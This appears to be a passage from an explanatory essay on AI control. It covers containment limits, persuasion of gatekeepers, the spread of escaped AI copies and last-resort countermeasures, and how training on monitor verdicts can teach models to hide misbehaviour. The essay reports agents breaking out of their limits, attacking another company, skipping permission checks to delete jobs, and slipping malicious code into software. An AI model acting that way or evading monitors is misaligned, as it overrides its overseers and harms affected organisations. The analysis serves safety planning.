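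The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that people have already beaten many of these safeguards. For example, the computer worm Stuxnet reached machines with no internet connection. The commentary also says there would probably not be time to keep reassessing security if AI improved quickly. These are good reasons not to expect the safeguards to hold against a superintelligence, but weaker reasons to do without them, because a safeguard that only a very skilled attacker can beat still stops or slows everyone else.

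### Why no program can check every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) raise a more theoretical objection in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible because of a limit on what any computer can work out.

The argument rests on the halting problem. Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that looks for a prime number above 1,000 soon stops, while one that looks for an even prime above 2 never does. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, which of the two will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm:

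1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. By answering whether the new program is harmful, the checker would therefore reveal whether T stops.
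5. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent system could run any program on input as complicated as the state of the world. Checking the system would mean checking every program, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it is little help in judging whether a particular barrier works. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk point out that engineers need to check particular programs, not all of them. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Developers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, though the researchers accept that such a system might still be very hard to predict in practice.

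Alfonseca and colleagues give an example of how hard small programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best known machine with five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps, and in 2021 nobody had proved that it was the best possible. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved it in 2024, although no single method can settle the question for machines of every size.

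The theorem also depends on its definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy that stops the system when it would do harm and lets it act when it would not. A developer who never switches the system on prevents all the harm it could do, but fails this test because some of its actions would have been harmless. The theorem rules out perfectly sorting harmful from harmless behaviour, which disconnecting a system from the network doesn't require. Step 2 of the proof itself relies on running a program in isolation.

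The original draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), claimed that containment was impossible. The published version claims this of "total containment" and adds that approximate methods could, at best, leave an arbitrarily small error rate. A control safety case needs the probability of catastrophe to be below a stated limit, not zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a case, though it doesn't help anyone build one.

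Later work has moved the argument to systems designed to be checkable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI from operations already proved safe and requiring it always to stop. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a fixed system of this kind can be checked in principle, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. If the system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can tell whether the next version will still be safe. Having a second AI check the first doesn't help, because a capable enough checker would need checking too.

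Gumbau Mezquita concludes that isolating an AI system always sacrifices its generality, the speed of checking or the certainty of the guarantee. Developers may accept that sacrifice. A coding agent that can't rewrite its own weights and has to wait an hour for approval of risky actions is less useful but may still be worth running.

### Persuading people to open the door

A system that can talk to people might persuade somebody to remove a barrier, so it may not need to break it. The essay *Shut up and do the impossible* gives "Humans are not secure systems" as the standard reply to proposals to keep a dangerous AI isolated in a computer.

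Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested in 2002 whether a contained AI could talk a person into releasing it. He played the AI in two games, and in each a volunteer gatekeeper had to talk to him for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper kept him in, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what changed the gatekeepers' minds. Gatekeepers won some later games.

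A few games between volunteers show that a gatekeeper can give in even when the only task is to keep saying no. They can't establish how often a real gatekeeper would give in, and the volunteers risked almost nothing by doing so.

There is now better evidence that AI systems are persuasive. In *Import AI 414*, Clark (2025) describes a large study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, was better than humans at leading people towards both correct and false answers. (Clark co-founded Anthropic.) But changing somebody's answer is much easier than getting a trained guard to break an important rule.

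*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by FAR.AI, tested whether models were willing to attempt persuasion when asked. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories or undermining human control, whereas earlier models had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Newer models have since replaced all three. Refusals are also weak evidence of what a model would do for its own purposes.

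Developers can require several people to agree before a system is let out of containment. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper, and half of its failed attempts are reported. If it keeps trying until it gets out or is reported, a single gatekeeper will release it 33% of the time. If three gatekeepers must agree and their decisions are independent, that falls to 1.6%. If half of the arguments that persuade one gatekeeper would persuade all three, it rises to about 18%. The gatekeepers should therefore have different employers or incentives, so that one argument is less likely to work on all of them.

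Developers can also restrict what an AI system can say to people. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to allow only yes or no answers. That leaves little room for persuasion, but it also rules out most of the work people want AI to do. AI systems can also get out without asking anyone, as the OpenAI agents did when they got onto the internet.

### An escaped system that still needs people

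An escaped copy of an AI system would probably run at first on computers that people own, power and repair, whether it had rented them or broken into them. People could stop it by switching off those computers if they knew which ones it was using. A system with its own computers, power supply and repair robots would be much harder to stop.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five things an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. It might be able to survive in one place with only some of these. There may be a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on machines that people can identify and has not yet built backups.

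Monitoring is most valuable in that period. Suppose the number of copies of an escaped system doubles every day, and responders have an independent 99% chance of finding and removing each copy.

| Day of response | Copies | Chance of removing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 72% |
| 7 | 128 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.003% |

Evidence of these copies has to come from outside the developer, for example from cloud companies that notice strange customers or network operators that see unusual traffic. In the RAND exercises about rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that the US government would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as they did in the scenario. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains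 control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that governments share more information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power.

### Last resorts against a worldwide rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer of RAND (2025) examines what the United States could do if all this failed. He considers an AI system that threatens humanity, is spreading around the world and can survive without people to maintain it. The paper covers three responses that one country could in theory carry out quickly and with worldwide effect.

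The first is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground, which can damage electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse could produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, but a windowless building with metal walls would weaken it tenfold. Data centres may therefore be among the less vulnerable targets. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

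Vermeer argues that this would make sense only if the pulse damaged the right equipment, enough weapons were available, the AI suffered more than humanity did, and other nuclear powers didn't retaliate. All four conditions are very unlikely to hold at once. Monitoring could reduce the number of targets by locating the machines the AI was using, but Vermeer points out that people who knew the location could often just cut the power there.

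The second response is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

| Target | Main obstacle | Why a rogue AI might continue |
|---|---|---|
| The system that routes traffic between networks | The US would need control of nearly all the largest network providers, many of them abroad | It could set up other routes |
| The system that translates website names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations run its central servers, three of them outside the US | It could use the numerical addresses directly |
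| Physical exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables | Satellites and private connections would remain |

Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but it wouldn't remove any of them. It would also disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Security teams would lose much of their monitoring because they collect most of their data over the same networks. They would need to identify infected machines before the shutdown, or have another way to communicate.

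The third response is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two responses, but highly speculative. A hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had only stolen computers. But a hunter that people could reliably control might be too constrained to win.

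The essay *Option control* describes a more pessimistic hypothesis, that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. If so, people would need to trust the pursuing agent about as much as they had once hoped to trust the one it was pursuing, and they would have to monitor both.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so countries should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. That pessimism applies to the most extreme case, and Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres, which would be the obvious choices against a system that still depended on machines people could find.

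### Planning the response in advance

Gruetzemacher proposes a framework for matching the response to the incident. It first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Response plans can help only with the costly cases. Among these, the framework distinguishes a system deliberately resisting people from an accident, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to intervene.

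| Class | If a system is resisting | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious disruption to infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches, human approval at set points |
| 1: restrictions on important infrastructure | Dividing or shutting networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns coordinated across countries |

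Circuit breakers should handle accidents. They act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. If a circuit breaker fails, it should disconnect the system. For a system that resists, Gruetzemacher recommends measures that escalate in steps and stay in place until people confirm that the threat is gone.

The framework does not cover detection and confirmation, which is a serious gap because its most drastic steps depend on them. Suppose an emergency shutdown would cost £1 trillion and has a 30% chance of preventing a £20 trillion catastrophe. It is worthwhile only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 17%. With a few ambiguous alerts, officials might put that chance at 5%. Matching records from several companies might raise it to 90%, which would justify the shutdown. Monitoring can also prevent a needless shutdown by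 showing that a threat is probably not real.

After stopping the spread, responders have to remove what is left. Gruetzemacher warns that a resisting system might leave dormant copies that restart when people relax the restrictions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a copy remains, and that each week it would have a 10% chance of being detected. After 30 weeks without a detection, the chance that one remains falls to about 4%. But if any remaining copy would stay dormant until the restrictions end, the chance is still 50%. Replacing the affected computers would be safer, though far more expensive. Reconnecting a few networks at a time, under close monitoring, might expose a dormant copy while people can still isolate it.

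In Gruetzemacher's framework, resilience includes preparing society for the side effects of the response. Backup power and stores of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly, so leaders would be more willing to order one in time. A system considering an escape might also take the threat of a shutdown more seriously.

The other kind of resilience is meant to stop an escaped system from becoming independent of people. Robots could require regular permission from computers under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Power stations could keep physical off switches that nobody can override through a network. Monitoring could reveal robots running without permission or attempts to tamper with the switches. If a system already had its own power, factories and robots, people could no longer stop it by switching off machines they controlled, though monitoring might still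 help them avoid it or find a weakness. These protections therefore have to be in place before an escape, and in enough countries that the system can't simply go where they are missing.

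## How imperfect monitoring can increase total risk

A company that trusts its monitor may run more agents, give them access to more systems, or release a model it would otherwise have withheld. Each use is safer than before, but there are more uses, so the total risk can rise.

While the risk of each use is small, the expected number of accidents is the number of uses multiplied by the risk per use. If a monitor removes a share k of the risk per use, and people respond by using the system m times as much, the total risk changes by a factor of

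m × (1 − k)

The total stays the same when m = 1 / (1 − k), and rises if use grows by more than that.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. It should expect 0.1 accidents a year. If a monitor halves the risk per agent, but the company feels reassured and triples its use to 3,000 agents, it should expect 0.15 accidents a year, 50% more than before.

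| Risk removed per use | Growth in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Growth in the number of agents offsets the monitor's benefit only if the monitor caused that growth. If the company would have run 3,000 agents anyway, the monitor has halved the risk. A company may also respond to a monitor by letting each agent work for longer or with wider permissions. That raises the risk per use, so the total risk can rise even if the number of agents doesn't.

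The extra work AI systems do may be worth a higher total risk. But the company gets most of the benefit while other people bear much of the risk, so it will tend to expand its use of AI further than they would choose.

### Seat belts, helmets and levees

Researchers have argued about this effect in road safety for half a century. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found signs that American drivers took more risks after the government introduced safety rules for cars. He concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. In a critique, Robertson (1977) pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars.

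In theory, an airbag can either reduce or increase a driver's risk. It makes a crash less harmful, which gives the driver less reason to drive slowly. Some drivers will keep their old speed and be safer, while others will speed up, perhaps by enough to end up in more danger than before.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State over five years, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. But they had no data on driving speeds. Only 16 accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

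Seat belt laws provide a larger test. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) used American data from 1983 to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5–9%. If wearing belts had made drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. The main estimates show no such increase, though a few alternative versions of the analysis do.

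Cyclists don't seem to respond to helmets by taking more risks either. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support the idea, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. Many of the other studies only compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, and careful people may be more likely to wear one. Only three studies measured the same cyclists first without a helmet and then with one, and none of those supported the idea.

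Flood protection looks much worse. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build behind it, and a flood big enough to overtop it then destroys far more. *When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 studies of particular places and found that 69.6% reported conclusive evidence of protection backfiring. Only 5.4% found that the effect was absent or that something had reduced it. But researchers may have chosen places where they expected to find the effect, and 42.9% of the studies looked only at how many people or buildings were in the flood's path. Fusinato and colleagues argue that these counts can't establish whether protection backfired, because they leave out how people see the risk, how they adapt to it and how well they could cope with a flood.

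AI companies have more in common with the builders behind the levee than with the cyclists. A cyclist chooses how to ride on an existing road and bears the risk personally. But people may build on a floodplain only because it has a levee, and a company may release an AI model only because it has safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 from general release until it had safeguards ready for Fable 5, a version with the same weights. Those safeguards could increase use without anyone at Anthropic becoming careless, because the company had made them a condition of release.

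### A filter that nobody knew was off

A safeguard that has stopped working can be worse than none if people still rely on it. Suppose a company limits how much work its agents do to keep its estimated risk of a serious accident at 1% a year. It believes its monitor removes 80% of the risk, so it allows five times as much work as it would without one. If the monitor has stopped working, the true risk is about 5% a year, compared with 1% if the company had known it had no monitor.

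In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filter for blocking requests for help with biological weapons had not run for about eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. The filter guards against misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by AI. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

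The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filter would have flagged. The records would therefore have contained no alarms from this traffic, whether or not contractors had asked for anything dangerous.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the outside world.

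Anthropic's published assurance was nonetheless wrong. When the company rated its biological and chemical weapons risk in February 2026, the filter was still missing and the company hadn't considered the contractor platforms. It has since raised the rating from "very low" to "low" and believes the discovery makes other, similar gaps more likely, which seems right.

Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents has also had gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed the missing jobs but had not noticed the agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs,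 but has no record that could confirm this. Separately, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in a type of traffic where its monitors read only 0.2% of exchanges.

A company can look for such gaps by regularly sending a harmless test example that the safeguard should flag. With one test a week, Anthropic could have found the missing filter in days, but only if the test went through a contractor's account, because the filter was working elsewhere.

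### Training a model on its monitor's verdicts

When a monitor catches a model misbehaving, the obvious next step is to train the behaviour away. If an alert lowers the model's score in training, the training can strengthen either good behaviour or misbehaviour that doesn't cause an alert, because both get the same score.

Suppose a model behaves well in 89% of its training episodes, misbehaves openly in 10% and misbehaves in a way the monitor misses in 1%. If training removes everything the monitor flags and leaves the rest in the same proportions, misbehaviour falls from 11% to about 1.1%, but the monitor, which used to catch ten of every 11 cases, now catches none. This is a good trade if the remaining misbehaviour is mostly sloppy work, but if it includes sabotage, the developer has lost the means of finding out.

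The real result could be worse than this, because training may also make hidden misbehaviour more common. Mowshowitz argues that developers should use monitoring results only as an emergency alarm, since any other use will teach models to obscure what they are doing. Most developers could not follow such a strict rule, because a developer whose models break into other companies to pass a test can hardly avoid training on conduct. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for stopping safely when the task is impossible.

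Pressure of this kind can also creep in by accident. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's discovery that the process calculating rewards had sometimes been able to see a model's chain of thought, so that the wording of the reasoning could affect the reward. The company estimated how often it had trained on such episodes:

| Model | Share of training episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
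| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

This put pressure on the same reasoning that monitors read, even though it wasn't training on a monitor's verdicts. Anthropic believes it made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, although the company saw no sign that the model's stated reasoning had become less faithful. Anthropic previously thought it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

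One compromise is to train on the verdicts of some monitors and keep at least one other out of training as an independent check. Even that check gradually becomes less reliable. If a developer makes ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alerts, the developer is selecting both for good behaviour and for the ability to hide bad behaviour.

### Small disasters as warnings

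Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that control measures could raise the risk of human extinction even if they work as intended. He expects AI accidents of every size. Monitoring and containment would prevent many of the small and medium ones, which tend to involve weaker systems and could frighten society into acting while it still can. The remaining failures would be rarer and involve more capable systems that are better at hiding. He points out that governments often acted on aviation safety problems only after people had died, even when experts already knew about the problems.

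Kulveit also mentions Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in 2023, whose strange behaviour alarmed people well outside the AI industry. He thinks proper control measures would have prevented both the behaviour and the alarm. Sceptics doubt that Sydney did much to prompt a serious response.

Their main reply is that a caught attempt is a warning. A developer that catches a model trying to start an unmonitored copy of itself learns about as much as it would by finding the copy a week later. Sabotage of research that isn't caught inside the company may never be caught. A capable system also has little reason to cause obvious damage until it has a good chance of winning, so a public accident may come too late to serve as a warning, or not happen at all.

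Kulveit answers that it matters who receives the warning. When a safety team catches a model misbehaving, the warning doesn't reach the public, and he doubts that the company would shut the model down.

OpenAI's actions in 2026 support him on this point. Its staff saw agents breaking out of their limits in May, in June and again in early July, and each time the evaluations carried on or soon resumed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release only after the agents had attacked another company. It moved staff to security and alignment work, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also began to write clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

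The public warning also reached other companies. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to most of its remaining internal use of frontier agents. The company also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices.

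Politicians were slower to act. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column published shortly after the disclosure, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. On 10 August the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic about its incidents and about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. In a second letter, Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't said whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, or whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it could guarantee no recurrence, but a letter from one congressman can't compel an answer. As an earlier section described, California first found that the July attack fell below its reporting threshold and then began to consider a lower one. So even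 a widely known attack on a real company produced a weaker early response from lawmakers than Kulveit's argument needs.

A bigger problem with his argument is that harm can serve as a warning only if somebody notices it. A Claude model broke into a real organisation's system in January 2026, and the break-in alerted nobody for about seven months. The Hugging Face attack became a public warning because Hugging Face's monitoring detected it and the two companies had kept records they could match.

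The chance that an incident leads to a strong response is the chance that somebody notices it multiplied by the chance that people then act strongly. As an invented example, suppose that without monitoring, people would notice 25% of incidents and respond strongly to 60% of those, because real damage has been done. Then 15% of incidents would lead to a strong response. With monitoring, the developer notices 80% but responds strongly to only 20% of those, because nothing terrible has happened yet, so the total is 16%, almost the same. If the developer had to publish what it caught, and this raised the 20% to 40%, the total would double to 32%. Kulveit's concern therefore supports making companies disclose the attempts they catch rather than ending monitoring.

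### Only one chance with a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the first time people run a misaligned system capable of defeating all of humanity, they have to handle it correctly. Engineers normally learn from failure, as they did with aircraft, but a failure with such a system would leave nobody to learn from it. This argument would leave monitoring with almost no value.

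Everything developers learned before that point came from systems that could not have won, and that may be the only reason those systems behaved well. Mowshowitz expects a tipping point of this kind. A model won't try a plan that it understands would fail or isn't worth the risk. It may keep behaving well long after it becomes capable of carrying out the plan, until the odds change. A spotless monitoring record from before that change would therefore be very weak evidence of how the model would behave afterward.

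Monitoring during the critical try would hardly help either. If a superintelligent system has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and a 5% chance of being caught and stopped, the earlier formula for a persistent system, s / (s + c), gives it about a 95% chance of eventually succeeding. Doubling the chance of stopping it to 10% lowers that only to 90%. Even 5% may be too high, since people would have to notice the attempt and then stop a system that is better than they are at almost everything.

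The argument seems right for a system like that. The best reply is that AI systems pass through many stages before reaching that point. The agents of July 2026 could break into another company but couldn't keep their access once people responded. Earlier that year, METR judged that agents inside the big AI companies could probably start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very robust. Monitoring does the most good with systems like these, which are dangerous but which people can still stop.

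Nobody knows how long this stage will last, or can be certain that the newest model hasn't left it. So a developer has to spread its bets. In this invented example, it is unsure which of three stages its system has reached:

| Stage | Chance that the system has reached it | Risk of catastrophe without monitoring | Risk with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to cause a catastrophe | 70% | 0% | 0% |
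| Dangerous, but people can stop it | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Able to defeat any response | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall | | 7% | 6% |

Monitoring does nothing in the last stage but still reduces risk by one percentage point. If a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, that reduction is worth £10 billion. Monitoring that cost £100 million would be worth buying even if the chance of being in the middle stage were only 0.2%. Someone would have to be extremely sure about a system's abilities to think that cheap monitoring was a waste of money.

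Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and still think developers are making a terrible mistake, because five of the remaining six percentage points of risk come from the stage where monitoring is useless. The benefit could also disappear if good monitoring results encourage the developer to build a more capable model. If that raises the chance of being in the last stage from 10% to 12%, the overall risk goes back up to 7%, the same as without monitoring.

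### Would the system have run anyway?

Whether monitoring lowers or raises the total therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Take a system that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if nobody monitors it and a 5% risk if somebody does:

| | No monitoring available | Monitoring available |
|---|---|---|
| The developer would run it anyway | 10% | 5% |
| The developer would run it only with monitoring | 0% | 5% |

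In the first row monitoring halves the risk, and in the second it creates all of it. Often nobody knows which row applies. If there is a probability a that the system would have run without monitoring, and with monitoring it is certain to run, then monitoring lowers the total risk only when

a > 1 − k

where k is again the share of the risk that monitoring removes. This is the earlier break-even rule applied to a single decision. A monitor that halves the risk lowers the total only if the system was more likely than not to run anyway. A monitor that removes 80% does so if there was more than a 20% chance.

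Competition complicates the second row, because refusing to run one system doesn't remove the risk from other companies' systems. A company that counts only the risk it adds to theirs can treat almost any system as one that would have run anyway, in a rival's data centres if not its own.

OpenAI has been in both rows within a few months. It ran the July evaluation without monitoring the agents' reasoning, and a monitor could only have made that run safer. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and by late August it had begun to restart some of the research it had stopped. If it would not have restarted a particular project without the new controls, then that project should be compared with not running it at all, and any risk the monitors miss is added risk.
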